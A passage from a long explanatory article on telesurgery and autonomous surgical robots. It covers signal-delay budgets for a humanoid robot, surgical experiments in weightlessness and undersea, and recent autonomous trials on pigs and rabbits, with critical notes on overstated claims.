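A delay also matters when the surgeon pulls on tissue and has to judge the tension by eye, because the surgeon sees the first sign of a tear late and keeps pulling until then. Pausing after each small movement is safer but slow, and it doesn't work well when a vessel is bleeding or the target moves as the patient breathes.

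There is no sharp limit on delay beyond which remote surgery becomes impossible. Marescaux and colleagues estimated that surgeons could work safely with a delay of up to about 300 ms. In tests by Anvari and colleagues (2005), surgeons finished every task with a delay of 500 ms, but longer delays led to more errors and slower work. With a delay of 900 ms, surgeons in Colorado and Ohio who were meant to remove pigs' kidneys in California could only assist the surgeons there, according to CancerNetwork's *Surgeons Perform Remote Robotic Animal Nephrectomy Over Public Internet*. The picture was also poor, so delay may not have been the only cause.

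A delay that keeps changing is harder to handle than a steady one, because the surgeon cannot learn how long to wait. In the first Kuwait operation, the delay averaged 181 ms but briefly exceeded 300 ms. The team switched to its backup network, and the surgeon did not notice. For later operations, the team used a relay server in Shanghai, and it thinks this helped reduce the worst delay to 216 ms.

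### Motion scaling and predictive displays

Yip's laboratory has considered delay before. In *LapSurgie*, Liang and colleagues name motion scaling and predictive displays as ways of reducing the harm.

With motion scaling, the instrument moves less than the surgeon's hand. The distance that the tip travels before the surgeon sees it is

*s* × *v* × *T*

where *s* is the scale, *v* is the speed of the hand and *T* is the total delay. If the hand moves at 20 mm per second and the delay is 300 ms, a scale of one gives 6 mm and a scale of one third gives 2 mm. The price is that the hand has to move three times as far for the same result, so the surgeon takes longer and has to use the clutch more often. A surgeon who makes up for this by moving the hand three times as fast loses the benefit.

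Robots that surgeons use in the same room, including the San Diego humanoid, also scale movements. But in telesurgery, engineers may choose a smaller scale to suit the delay.

A predictive display changes the picture instead, using the surgeon's latest commands to draw the instrument where it should be now on top of the delayed video. The surgeon steers the drawn instrument without waiting for the real one to appear there. This works best in empty space. The computer can calculate where a rigid tool will go, but it has much more trouble predicting how fat will stretch or where blood will run, which is what a surgeon most needs to see.

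Predicting the tool's position would be harder with the humanoid. A useful prediction needs an accurate model of the tool, but when the San Diego system traced circles in bench tests, they deviated from the commanded radius by about 10 mm. An overlay with that error could show the tool on the wrong side of the cystic duct. Software could correct the overlay by finding the real tip in the video, but breathing and the robot's drift would keep changing the error.

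*LapSurgie* also makes the fair criticism that research on reducing the effects of delay does not help a hospital that has no robot. The humanoid is meant to solve the lack of robots, but it has made the delay worse.

### A delay budget for the humanoid

The total delay in a remote operation is roughly

robot's own delay + network round trip + video processing and display

The total delay includes the whole round trip, because the surgeon's command has to travel out and the picture has to travel back. The humanoid's own delay was 156 ms, according to the pig study. The team did not measure the video delay, so the estimates below use Tai and colleagues' figures of 20 ms for coding and decoding and 21 ms for display. The last column replaces the hand-held tools with the laboratory's later adapter for da Vinci instruments, which cut the robot's own delay to about 20 ms.

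| Route | Network round trip | Total with the pig-study system | Tip travel in that time at 20 mm per second | Total with the later adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hefei–Hangzhou, 450 km | 17 ms | 214 ms | 4 mm | 78 ms |
| Beijing–Urumqi, 2,800 km | 48 ms | 245 ms | 5 mm | 109 ms |
| Shanghai–Kuwait, 6,935 km | 167 ms | 364 ms | 7 mm | 228 ms |
| Geostationary satellite | At least 480 ms | At least 677 ms | 14 mm | At least 541 ms |

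With the system that operated on the pigs, a limit of 300 ms would leave 103 ms for the network, which is enough for any of the Chinese routes but not for Shanghai to Kuwait. Tai and colleagues cite 200 ms as the level below which surgeons do not notice a delay. That limit would leave only 3 ms for the network, so the total delay would exceed 200 ms even between neighbouring cities. With the later adapter, the total delay would be under 300 ms on all the cable routes.

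These are estimates. The Kuwait figure may already include some video processing time, in which case its total would be up to 41 ms lower but still above 300 ms. No published operation has used a humanoid over any of these routes.

The robot's own delay is therefore a bigger obstacle than the network for most connections within a country. This helps the San Diego team, because engineers can reduce a robot's delay but cannot make light go faster. It is also a reason to be careful with manufacturers' figures. MicroPort's *Toumai® Tele-Robotic Surgical System Becomes First Globally Approved For Commercial Use* gives delays of under 150 ms for operations across countries and continents, but the average delay in each of the five Toumai operations in Kuwait was longer. Light in glass would take about 170 ms just to travel the 17,000 km path to Luanda and back.

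The satellite row matters for the places the team most wants to reach, because ships and many battlefields and disaster zones have no cable. The 480 ms is only the time a signal takes to travel up to a satellite 36,000 km high and back down, twice. In 2001, Marescaux and colleagues put the real delay at nearly 1.5 seconds. They thought low-orbit satellites might solve the problem, and MicroPort now lists satellite-linked and ship-based operations among the Toumai's achievements.

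### Who still has to be there

Even a perfect link moves only the surgeon's hands and eyes. Somebody has to look after the patient, and in every one of these projects there was a capable team at the other end. Wang and colleagues put a second console in the operating room so that a local surgeon could take over. In Kuwait, an experienced robotic surgeon stood by, with written rules for when to step in:

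- The patient's circulation became unstable, or a complication occurred during surgery.
- The delay stayed above 300 ms for more than five minutes.
- The network failed and the team lost picture or sound.
- The robot developed a fault.
- The team suspected a cyber-attack.

The local surgeon could take control in under five seconds. If the robot itself failed, the surgeon could switch to the hospital's da Vinci, ordinary keyhole tools or open surgery. A humanoid at a small hospital would need a similar plan.

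The pig operations show which of the bedside jobs the present humanoid can do.

| Job | Who did it in San Diego | Could a humanoid replace them? |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | A veterinarian | No. In the mannequin tests, a G1 needed a person's help to place a breathing tube |
| Opening the abdomen and placing ports | Surgeons | Nobody has tried |
| Positioning and recalibrating the robot | Surgeons and engineers | Not yet. The team had to do this twelve times in two operations |
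| Main dissection | The humanoid, with a surgeon at the console | Yes, in two pigs |
| Holding the camera and tissue | Mostly a human assistant | Partly. A second humanoid did this briefly |
| Closing the duct and artery | A person with hand-held tools | Not until someone builds a clip applier that fits |
| Taking over in an emergency | Surgeons in the room, who were not needed | No, if the robot or the link has failed |

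Developing a clip applier is ordinary engineering work, and a humanoid could plausibly hold a camera for a whole operation. Recalibration is a more serious problem for a remote hospital, because the engineers would be as far away as the surgeon. The gap in the last row is the hardest to close, because adding more humanoids does not help when they all depend on the same connection. A robot that loses its connection can hold its instruments still, as the G1 did during pauses, but holding still will not stop a bleeding artery.

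The argument that remotely controlled robots would improve access to surgery has a problem for gallbladder removal. Every general surgeon learns this operation, so a local surgeon who can safely take over halfway through can probably do all of it, and the hospital would gain little from a robot. A hospital without such a surgeon has nobody to rescue the patient if the robot stops.

The Canadian service suggests a way around this. A local surgeon may be able to control bleeding and finish an operation safely but lack the experience to do an advanced one alone. Telesurgery is useful there because it adds an expert to a team that is already competent. But the operations that call for an expert tend to need stitching, a long reach or a strong pull, which are the G1's weak points, so a purpose-built remote robot would suit them better.

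Telesurgery also does less for a shortage of surgeons than Yip implies. With one surgeon at the console and another standing by, each operation takes up more of surgeons' time than it would in person. It saves travel and lets a specialist in one city treat patients in several others. That helps if certain places lack specialists, but not if there are too few surgeons overall.

A cheaper option is for the expert to advise the local surgeon over a video link during the operation. In two of the Kuwait operations, a trainee removed lymph nodes under the guidance of the surgeon in Shanghai, who never had to take the controls. Advice still works with a longer delay than direct control of an instrument allows, and it doesn't require a robot. For an ordinary gallbladder operation in a rural hospital, video advice would usually be a better first step than a humanoid.

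The case for humanoids is stronger where the alternative is no operation. After an earthquake or near a front line, patients may die before they reach a hospital, so a higher risk of failure could be acceptable. A 35 kg robot is also much easier to fly in than a da Vinci. But MicroPort reports that surgeons have already operated remotely with a vehicle-mounted Toumai, so other surgical robots can travel too. A field hospital would still need anaesthesia, sterile instruments, blood, power and someone to care for the patient afterwards. Its surgeons would mostly treat bleeding and torn organs, which are much harder to deal with through small ports than a healthy pig's gallbladder.

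## Experiments in surgery for spaceflight

Shanglei Liu told UC San Diego that the humanoid would be easy to deploy to many places, "even to space". Cockerill put the suggestion in a headline and explained that Liu based it on the robot's small size and ease of transport. The team did no experiments connected with space, and Liang and colleagues do not mention spaceflight in their paper.

Other researchers have worked on surgery in space for decades, because a crew far from Earth cannot send a patient home. The International Space Station always has a spacecraft ready to take a patient back to Earth. *Surgery for interplanetary space missions* (Khanna, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the first reported medical evacuation from the station, in early 2026, when NASA used one of these spacecraft to bring back four astronauts. The paper also cites simulations of a four-person mission to Mars.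 The chance of a medical problem that would justify immediate evacuation if it happened on the station was 29% on a journey of standard length and 6% on a faster one.

On the faster mission, the leading surgical reasons for evacuation were kidney stones and dental abscesses, and appendicitis was among the main causes of death. Khanna and colleagues do not list gallbladder disease among the leading risks, so a robot that could only remove gallbladders would be of little use to a crew.

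### Operating without weight

Researchers can produce weightlessness for up to 30 seconds at a time by flying an aircraft along a steep arc, as *Surgery in the Next Space Missions* explains. Between these periods, everyone aboard feels heavier than normal. Surgeons have to divide an operation into parts that each fit within one weightless period.

Open surgery by hand has gone fairly well in these conditions, as long as the surgeon, patient and instruments are strapped down. In one experiment described by Khanna and colleagues, ten surgeons opened the abdomen of a realistic model, found a hidden source of bleeding and packed it. They found the work harder overall than on the ground, but rated most stages about the same. The model also lost less blood while they searched.

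Keyhole surgery gave more mixed results. When 20 surgeons tried four basic tasks on a training box, they completed fewer of them in weightlessness than on the ground. *Individual predictors of sensorimotor adaptability* describes another flight experiment in which people squeezed the handles of keyhole tools harder and tied worse knots. Participants might have done better with more practice and without the constant switching between weightlessness and extra weight.

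Operations on pigs were more reassuring about the view inside the abdomen. Researchers had feared that the bowel would float in front of the camera, but the elastic tissue that anchors it held it back. The abdomen also became rounder, which made more room. Without gravity, however, tilting the table would not move other organs off the gallbladder, so a person or robot might have to hold more tissue aside.

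The most demanding surgery in orbit took place on the Neurolab space shuttle mission in 1998. The crew anaesthetised rats (Khanna and colleagues say mice), operated on them and closed the wounds. The crew's dexterity seemed unaffected, but they took longer to operate than on Earth because they had to keep every instrument and supply from floating away. The operators were a physician and a veterinarian who had trained for nearly two years, so the result is weak evidence of what an ordinary astronaut could do.

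A surgical robot, the M7 built by the research institute SRI International, has also flown in one of these aircraft. A sensor measured the aircraft's acceleration, and the robot's software damped the surgeon's handles to compensate. Operators found it much easier to sew a running stitch with this compensation while gravity was changing, but it did not help in steady weightlessness. It would therefore be more useful in a manoeuvring spacecraft or a moving ambulance than in a spacecraft coasting to Mars.

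### Under the sea

NASA has also rehearsed remote medicine in Aquarius, a laboratory about 19 metres below the sea off Florida. Crews live there for days at a time on missions called NEEMO (NASA Extreme Environment Mission Operations). Gravity inside is normal, so these missions test the effects of isolation, cramped quarters and communication delays.

On NEEMO 7, in 2004, the surgeon Mehran Anvari guided the crew from 1,300 miles (2,100 km) away through several procedures on simulated patients, including a gallbladder removal. Anvari had set up the Canadian service between Hamilton and North Bay the year before. Afterwards he said in *NEEMO's Undersea Operations* that it was "possible, and quite safe" to guide an untrained person through a complex medical task. The crew showed that it was possible, but could not establish its safety using simulated patients.

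Ordinary surgical robots were too big for the laboratory, so in 2006 the NEEMO 9 crew assembled the portable M7. Anvari used it from Hamilton to stitch a simulated blood vessel. Medical Device Daily and *NASA's NEEMO 9* give the signal delay as two seconds, while Khanna and colleagues give three. Both figures are probably right, because ITBusiness.ca's *NEEMO 9 researchers test signal latency in tele-robotic surgery* reports that the natural delay was 350 to 500 milliseconds and that the researchers wanted to test delays of two to three seconds. The stitching worked, but tying one knot took ten minutes when the delay was set to imitate the Moon.

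In 2007, NEEMO 12 tested a way to work around the delay. The M7 robot held an ultrasound probe and a needle. A surgeon steered the probe with a delay of half a second to a second, found a simulated blood vessel and marked the target. The robot then inserted the needle by itself along a line the team had already set, so the delay could slow the surgeon's choice of target but could not make the needle overshoot.

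### spaceMIRA

NEEMO 9 also carried small robots from Nebraska, according to the University of Nebraska's medical centre. Shane Farritor, an engineer who worked on them, later led the development of MIRA, a surgical robot shaped like a tube with two arms at one end. Surgeons put the arms into the patient through a cut and control them from a console. In 2024, a modified version, spaceMIRA, became the first surgical robot on the International Space Station.

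The robot weighed about 2 pounds (0.9 kg), was 30 inches (76 cm) long and worked inside a locker the size of a microwave oven. It had a camera, a grasper on its left arm and scissors on its right. Ten rubber bands simulated tissue. The operator had to grasp each band, pull it tight and cut it at the front and back, for a total of 20 possible cuts. ASME's *Robotic Surgeon Makes Rounds in Orbit* reports that the robot first cut along a preprogrammed path and that surgeons then took control from the ground.

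On 10 February 2024, six surgeons took turns at a console in Lincoln, Nebraska. They cut all ten bands, according to Nebraska Public Media's *UNL-developed robot completes surgical simulation in space* (2024). Engineers tried different motion scales to compensate for the delay. Michael Jobst, the surgeon who went first, said the movements were slower than in an operating room.

The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Surgical robot passes space test with flying colors* (2024) puts the delay at two thirds to three quarters of a second. ASME gives about 0.8 seconds, and the American College of Surgeons gives 0.85. NASA sends its signals through relay satellites much farther out than the station, which typically makes the round trip about 500 milliseconds. The station orbits about 400 km up, so a direct radio signal could make the round trip in under 3 milliseconds.

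The test showed that surgeons can control a small robot in weightlessness through a delay well above the 300 milliseconds often given as a limit. The task was still easy, because rubber bands stay fixed in place and do not bleed or move with breathing. The surgeons also had to avoid cutting a band into separate pieces, because loose debris could endanger the station. Khanna and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they were still waiting for formal results comparing the robot's performance in orbit and on Earth.

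### The Moon and Mars

Beyond Earth orbit, the speed of light sets a minimum delay that no engineer can reduce. The minimum round trip is

2 × distance / speed of light

The Moon is about 384,000 km away, so a signal takes 1.28 seconds each way. According to *robotic surgery in space iii* (2009), Mars is between 56 million and 399 million km away, so a signal takes 3 to 22 minutes each way. The table shows how far an instrument would travel and how much blood a patient would lose during one round trip of the signal. It assumes, for illustration, a bleeding rate of 100 ml a minute.

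| Location | Round trip | Tip travel at 20 mm per second | Blood lost at 100 ml per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space station, as with spaceMIRA | About 0.8 s | 16 mm | 1 ml |
| Moon | 2.56 s | 51 mm | 4 ml |
| Mars, closest | 6.2 min | 7.5 m | 620 ml |
| Mars, farthest | 44 min | 53 m | 4.4 litres |

Operating from Earth on a patient on the Moon would be slow and dangerous. To keep the instrument tip from overshooting by more than 3 mm, roughly the overshoot that the San Diego robot's own delay causes, the surgeon would have to move it at about 1.2 mm per second. At that speed, crossing 5 cm would take more than 40 seconds. The surgeon could instead make short movements and wait after each one, but a thousand waits would add 43 minutes.

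Breathing makes the delay harder to manage because it moves the liver. A patient on a ventilator might take 12 breaths a minute, or one every five seconds, and the lunar delay is about half that. If the surgeon aimed at the liver at one end of its movement, the instrument would arrive when the liver was near the other end. Software could allow for a regular breathing rhythm, but it could not predict a tear or a spurting artery.

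*Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery* (Lim, Richter and colleagues, 2025), from Michael Yip's laboratory, reports that the best motion scale depends on both the delay and the operator, and proposes fitting it to each surgeon. Doing so should reduce errors, but the surgeon would still see any bleeding more than a second late.

Khanna and colleagues call telesurgery from Earth impossible anywhere beyond the space station. This is too strong for the Moon, since Anvari stitched a model under a similar delay. In an emergency with no alternative, a surgeon on Earth might still be able to drain an abscess or place a few clips. They are right about Mars, because at its greatest distance the patient in the example would lose most of an adult's blood before the surgeon's first response arrived. The Sun also blocks direct contact for about two weeks each time it comes between the two planets.

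### Who would operate instead

When a crew is beyond the reach of telesurgery, either a crew member can control a surgical robot from a console on board, or the robot can do some of the work itself.

Having a console on board would remove the long delay, but a surgeon would still be needed to operate it. Medical officers on the space station get 40 hours of medical training before flight. On the San Diego ring task, novices using the humanoid had about twice the error score of surgeons, and moving rings is far easier than recognising a bile duct. Experts on Earth could advise a crew on the Moon almost as they advised the NEEMO 7 crew, but a crew on Mars would wait up to 44 minutes for an answer.

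A Mars crew might also be too small. If one member of a four-person crew needs an operation, three are left. The pig operations needed at least three people for the surgery and anaesthetic, plus engineers. A Mars crew using the same system would have nobody free to fix it or deal with any other problem on the ship.

Autonomous robots would solve both problems if they were good enough, but Khanna and colleagues do not expect robots to make independent surgical decisions soon. They favour sharing the work, as on NEEMO 12, where a person picks the points for a stitch, the robot plans a path, and the person approves it before the robot moves.

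Engineers are developing similar methods for construction. *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* (2026), published in November, describes a robot that learns a task from human demonstrations in a mock lunar setting with no signal delay. The robot then attempts the task alone, and an operator takes over if it fails. This plan is sensible for assembly because a structure can be left half-finished, but surgery may not allow such a pause.

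### Robonaut 2

NASA's humanoid robot Robonaut 2 arrived at the International Space Station in 2011 to help with tasks that call for human-like hands, and it returned to Earth in 2018. NASA also explored whether doctors could use it to treat people from a distance.

A person with brief training guided the robot through an ultrasound scan of a mannequin, according to NASA's *Robonaut 2*. Operators also tried using a syringe and putting a breathing tube into a mannequin. Khanna and colleagues write that the surgeon wore virtual-reality goggles and touch-feedback gloves. They date this work to after the robot's return to Earth, but CBS News reported on the ultrasound and syringe tests while it was still in orbit, saying that an identical robot on the ground did them. No humanoid has done a medical procedure in space.

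Zsolt Garami, a doctor who helped with the training, said in *NASA Teaches Humanoid Robonaut 2 Medical Skills for Space Emergencies (Video)* that the robot was "learning really fast", but a person controlled it, so the operator was probably the one learning. NASA calls Robonaut 2 "well suited" to performing medical procedures on people in remote places, a claim that goes well beyond the tests on mannequins. The robot's hands were too large, its thumbs lacked support at the base, and operators could not fully control its wrists and arms.

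### A humanoid or a small surgical robot

In arguing from size, Liu compares the humanoid with a da Vinci, which nobody is likely to send into space. The G1 weighs about 35 kg, nearly 40 times as much as the 0.9 kg spaceMIRA. This ratio exaggerates the difference because spaceMIRA's weight excludes its console, computer and locker, although a humanoid would also need a console, camera and instruments. MIRA also has a much stronger medical record. Surgeons used it in 2021 to remove part of a patient's colon, and ASME reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved it.

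The best argument for a humanoid is that it could do other work between emergencies, since a surgical robot might go unused for an entire mission. Khanna and colleagues want a space robot to handle scientific samples and other routine work, then switch to surgery with different attachments. Regular use would also keep the crew in practice with its controls. A humanoid might hold an ultrasound probe or a dental tool as needed, which suits the mixture of problems a crew is likely to have. But the robot would have to do all these jobs well, and the G1 has not been shown to do so. A pair of arms mounted on a rail might do most of them with less mass.

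Legs are of little use in weightlessness. If a free-floating 35 kg robot pushed on something fixed with a force of 5 newtons, about the weight of a half-litre bottle of water on Earth, it would drift back 7 cm in the first second. It would therefore have to hold on to the cabin. NASA later gave Robonaut 2 legs with grippers instead of feet. Clamping the G1 in place would at least prevent the drift that interrupted the pig operations, if the crew fastened the patient to the same structure. MIRA would also need a firm mount, but a much smaller one.

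Heat is another problem for the G1, which sometimes overheated in San Diego. Warm air does not rise in weightlessness, so a motor cools more slowly unless a fan moves the air. Extra retraction would also make the motors work harder.

Both robots share the main advantage of keyhole surgery in a cabin. *Robot-assisted surgery in space* points out that a closed abdomen keeps blood and other fluids out of the air the crew breathes. Surface tension also helps contain blood by making it cling to tissue in domes, although a cut artery can throw off droplets. The ports still have to seal well, and fluid can escape when an instrument comes out. In one flight experiment on pigs, salt water crept up an instrument and floated into the cabin.

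A robot like MIRA, which works through one cut, leaves fewer openings to seal and fits more easily inside a protective enclosure. The G1 worked through several ports and stood entirely outside the patient, so an enclosure would have to surround its moving arms or seal around them. The G1 might be able to reach through glove ports made for astronauts, but its short arms would make that difficult.

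A small surgical robot is therefore the better choice for a spacecraft if surgery is the main purpose. A humanoid makes more sense at a base on the Moon or Mars, where there is some gravity to help it stand, more room and plenty of other work for it to do. Even there, the crew might prefer to have the humanoid assist while a smaller robot does the cutting.

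## Experiments in which the robot operates on its own

A crew on Mars could not wait for a surgeon on Earth, so it would need a robot that could do at least part of an operation by itself. Michael Yip also sees both autonomous and remotely operated humanoids as ways to give more patients access to surgery. The robot in the pig operations could not do any part of the surgery by itself. Other teams have built robots that cut, clip or stitch on their own, but these were purpose-built surgical robots or industrial-style arms, not humanoids.

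### Who did what in the pig operations

The surgeon at the console chose every movement of the instrument tips and jaws. The software calculated the arm motions needed to produce each movement and kept each instrument shaft pivoting at its port.

None of the software Liang and colleagues describe could recognise a gallbladder or a bile duct. It determined only how to move the arm, and people made every decision about the pig.

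### A scale of autonomy

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-level scale of autonomy and applies it to 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared, or cleared again with new features, between 2015 and 2023.

| Level | Who does what | Robots cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | The surgeon operates without a robot | Not counted |
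| 1: Robot assistance | The surgeon directly and continuously controls every movement. The robot may filter out tremor or restrict where the instruments can go | 42 |
| 2: Task autonomy | The surgeon picks a task and supplies the details, and the robot carries out preprogrammed actions | 4 |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | The robot proposes plans for the particular patient, the surgeon chooses or changes one, and the robot carries it out | 3 |
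| 4: High-level autonomy | The robot chooses the plan. The surgeon approves it and supervises, but the robot should be able to finish without help | 0 |
| 5: Full autonomy | The robot makes every decision, including those before the operation, and needs no approval | 0 |

The humanoid in San Diego was at Level 1, like the da Vinci. The three robots at Level 3 mill bone for artificial joints, guide needles for prostate biopsies and harvest hair for transplants. They have more autonomy than a da Vinci but do narrower jobs. Bone is also easier to plan for than a gallbladder because it keeps its shape when a tool touches it, so a scan taken before the operation stays accurate.

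Other papers use different scales. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial robots at Level 0, and *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4. A robot's stated level therefore means little without the name of the scale.

These bone and eye machines already carry out programmed steps on patients. Systems that learn to operate on soft tissue are much less advanced. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review, found no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI in people.

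### STAR

In work published in 2022, the robot STAR sewed bowel together in live pigs, following rules its engineers had written themselves. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an endoscope combined 3D imaging with near-infrared light, which picked out markers on the tissue. The software used these to plan stitches on the curved surface of the bowel, then worked through a fixed sequence of stages.

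STAR's software proposed plans and a person chose among them, which puts the robot at about Level 3 on Lee and colleagues' scale. According to *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, control also shifted between the surgeon and the robot depending on the software's confidence level.

STAR showed that a robot could do delicate work on soft, moving tissue. But the method needed special equipment, and engineers would have to write new rules for each new task. Axel Krieger, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University who worked on STAR, has since turned to robots that learn from examples.

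### Clipping and cutting dead pigs' gallbladders

Krieger's newer system, SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer), controlled a da Vinci robot. Kim, Chen and colleagues reported in *SRT-H* (July 2025) that it had worked on eight pig gallbladders without anyone intervening. Krieger told Science Friday in *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the robot put three clips on the artery and three on the bile duct, then cut each between the clips. The team divided this work into 17 steps, and the robot completed all of them on every gallbladder.

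The programme's title overstates what the robot did. The robot worked on gallbladders that had been taken out of dead pigs, and it paused while people loaded new clips and swapped the clip applier for the cutter. It did only the middle part of the operation, the clipping and cutting. It did not clear the fat from around the duct and artery or peel the gallbladder off the liver. In San Diego, the humanoid did those two jobs under a surgeon's control, and people did the clipping and cutting by hand.

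The part that SRT-H did requires precision, but the most dangerous decision is an earlier one, when a surgeon has to establish which tube is the cystic duct before anyone clips it. One label in the training data, "place second clip on left tube", specifies where to work once someone has laid out the anatomy. The test did not show whether the system would detect the error if the left tube were the main bile duct.

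### How SRT-H learns

SRT-H uses imitation learning. People operated the robot by hand while the team recorded the video and each arm's movements. The team then trained the system to match the operators' movements in the same situations as closely as possible.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports about 17 hours of recordings from 34 gallbladders, divided into roughly 16,000 labelled sequences. The average sequence therefore lasts about four seconds. The team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), gives a higher figure of about 18,000 demonstrations.

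The system has two AI models, which work in a cycle:

1. Every three seconds, the high-level model looks at the five latest pictures from the endoscope. It names the next step, decides whether the robot needs to correct a mistake and, if so, suggests a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me".
2. The system passes on one instruction. If the robot needs a correction, this is the correction, and otherwise it is the next step.
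3. The low-level model combines the instruction with pictures from the endoscope and two cameras on the robot's wrists. It then produces about two seconds of movement for the arms.

Splitting the work this way helps with a basic weakness of learning by imitation. Experts seldom miss, so recordings of good surgery contain few examples of how to recover from a miss. A robot that drifts slightly off course can end up in a position that the recordings don't cover, make a worse mistake there and drift further.

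The team therefore recorded deliberate mistakes. A person put the robot in a bad position, for instance with the clip applier misaligned, and then showed it how to recover. In one of the team's videos, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, and the high-level model redirects it to one.

Recovering from mistakes matters more as a procedure gets longer. A robot that got each step right 97% of the time but could not recover from mistakes would complete all 17 steps in only about 60% of operations. The high-level model chose the right type of correction 70% of the time, yet the robot completed the procedure on every gallbladder. A wrong correction does little harm if the system checks again three seconds later and the first mistake has not damaged anything. Cutting a duct is irreversible, though a misplaced clip can sometimes be replaced.

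The eight successes are encouraging, but they are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as about 37%. In a small comparison with one expert surgeon, the robot was nearly 41% slower, although its movements were shorter and smoother. Krieger said that the team ran it slowly to give people time to step in. The robot and the surgeon both used altered instruments that did not clip or cut, so that they could work on the same tissue.

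Dead tissue is also much easier to operate on, because it does not bleed or move with breathing. In one test the team added red dye to imitate blood, and the system still worked. This tested whether the system could cope with a change in how the tissue looked, but not whether it could handle bleeding that continues until someone stops it.

### Live animals in Hong Kong and mainland China

A team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong tested its AI on a live animal sooner. In August 2025, the university announced that the AI had used a surgical robot called Sentire to pull tissue aside, pick up gauze and clip a blood vessel (CUHK, 2025). The system worked from the ordinary endoscope image, without markers or extra sensors.

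The Hong Kong team used reinforcement learning, rather than recordings of surgeons, to train its system. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions and learns to favour those that earn a reward. The system practised only in a simulator, and the team then transferred it directly to the real robot. Practice in a simulator is inexpensive and harms no animals, but it works only if the simulator resembles real tissue closely enough.

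The robot performed three separate assisting tasks rather than a whole operation. CUHK said the automated arm could serve as a surgeon's "third hand". The university called these the first tests of several automated surgical tasks on a live animal, which is a narrower claim than the first autonomous operation.

A few months later, the Chinese company Shanghai MicroPort MedBot said that its Toumai robot, which was used in many of the long-distance operations, had operated on a 30 kg pig without human intervention on 24 December 2025. Firstpost's *China’s AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* (2026) and News of Bahrain's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention* report that the robot clamped and cut the bile duct, though the duct cut in a gallbladder removal is normally the cystic duct.

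This claim is the weakest because it rests on a company statement and news reports rather than a scientific paper. Firstpost's headline says the robot had no human assistance, but its article says it handled "nearly the entire procedure". Neither account explains who placed the ports, exposed the duct, changed the instruments or removed the gallbladder.

MedBot also said that the robot got 88% of the steps right on its first attempt and then corrected the rest. That could mean 7 steps out of 8 or 15 out of 17. More importantly, the figure does not show whether the errors were harmless, such as a missed grasp, or possibly harmful, such as a cut in the wrong place.

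### Live rabbits in Seoul

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, September 2026) gives a much fuller account of an autonomous experiment on live animals. Yee and colleagues report that a robot in Seoul removed the appendix from three of four rabbits. The robot used two general-purpose arms, the kind of machine that would make the fairest comparison with a humanoid.

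The team also collected demonstrations in a new way, without a robot. A surgeon operated on four other live rabbits with ordinary keyhole instruments, each with a small box of sensors clipped to its shaft. The sensors recorded how the shaft tilted and turned, how deep it went and how far the jaws opened. This produced 849 usable demonstrations lasting 135 minutes in total.

The resulting model learned to grasp the appendix, lift it, bring in the second instrument and cut with electric current. The surgeon's part was still large:

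- The surgeon placed the instruments and checked their starting positions before handing over control.
- The surgeon pressed a key to tell the model which of the four stages of the operation it was in.
- The surgeon watched throughout and could take back control at any moment.

The model controlled the Seoul robot for 34, 17 and 15 seconds in the three successful operations. Saying that this robot removed the appendix is therefore about as incomplete as saying that the San Diego robot removed the gallbladder. The San Diego robot worked for much longer, but surgeons made all the decisions, while the Seoul robot decided how to move only briefly.

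In the fourth rabbit, one of the arms started in an awkward position and a safety limit stopped it before the model could act. The surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week with no visible problems. Three successes in four attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 99% for the success rate, so four attempts are too few to estimate reliability well.

The team wanted software to recognise the stage of the operation, but its labels matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time, about what choosing at random among the four stages would achieve. The software had worked better on familiar images and failed when the team used a different endoscope. A system can thus move its instruments accurately without correctly identifying the stage of the operation.

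### Assistants first

Yip does not expect humanoids to replace surgeons soon. In a July 2025 article summarised by UC San Diego, he argues that the route to autonomy begins with assisting surgeons. A humanoid could hold an ultrasound probe or a camera, or pass instruments while keeping them sterile. These jobs are common, tiring and relatively low-risk, and nurses or other surgeons do them now. A year later, Yip told Oitzman that an autonomous surgical assistant was one of the team's goals.

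Automating the assistant's job before the surgeon's makes practical sense. Krieger says a surgeon should always supervise an autonomous robot, but a surgeon watching a robot operate cannot treat anyone else. Supervised autonomy may make the work less tiring, but it does little to relieve a shortage of surgeons. An autonomous assistant works beside a surgeon who is there anyway, so it could free the person who now holds the camera.

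Recent experiments suggest that such assistants are closer than autonomous surgeons:

- *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that controlled the camera throughout complete operations on live subjects. The view was better than with a human assistant, and the surgeons reported a lower workload.
- Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SimRetract*, had a robot arm take over a retractor, a tool that holds a wound open, from a surgeon's hand. In 50 trials on a model, it grasped the tool 90% of the time and kept the tissue in place 78% of the time.
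- *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested a robot that follows the surgeon's stitching and manages the thread. It concludes that this kind of help is feasible.

Camera work is a sensible first task to automate, because a poor view is usually easy to notice and correct. Retraction is harder, and a person would have to stay close by if the retractor robot failed to hold the tissue in more than a fifth of handovers during real operations. None of these three systems needed a humanoid robot.

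### Borrowing skills from other robots

Yip argues for humanoids because training an AI to perform surgery takes a huge number of examples, and collecting them on today's surgical robots would cost too much and raise privacy problems. Companies building industrial humanoids are already training foundation models, which are large AI models that learn from broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. In Yip's view, surgical robots with similar arms and hands could use those models too.

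Yip also wants to transfer skills between different robots. He told Oitzman that he would like to take an autonomous procedure designed for a da Vinci, "basically copy and paste it", and have it work on a humanoid.

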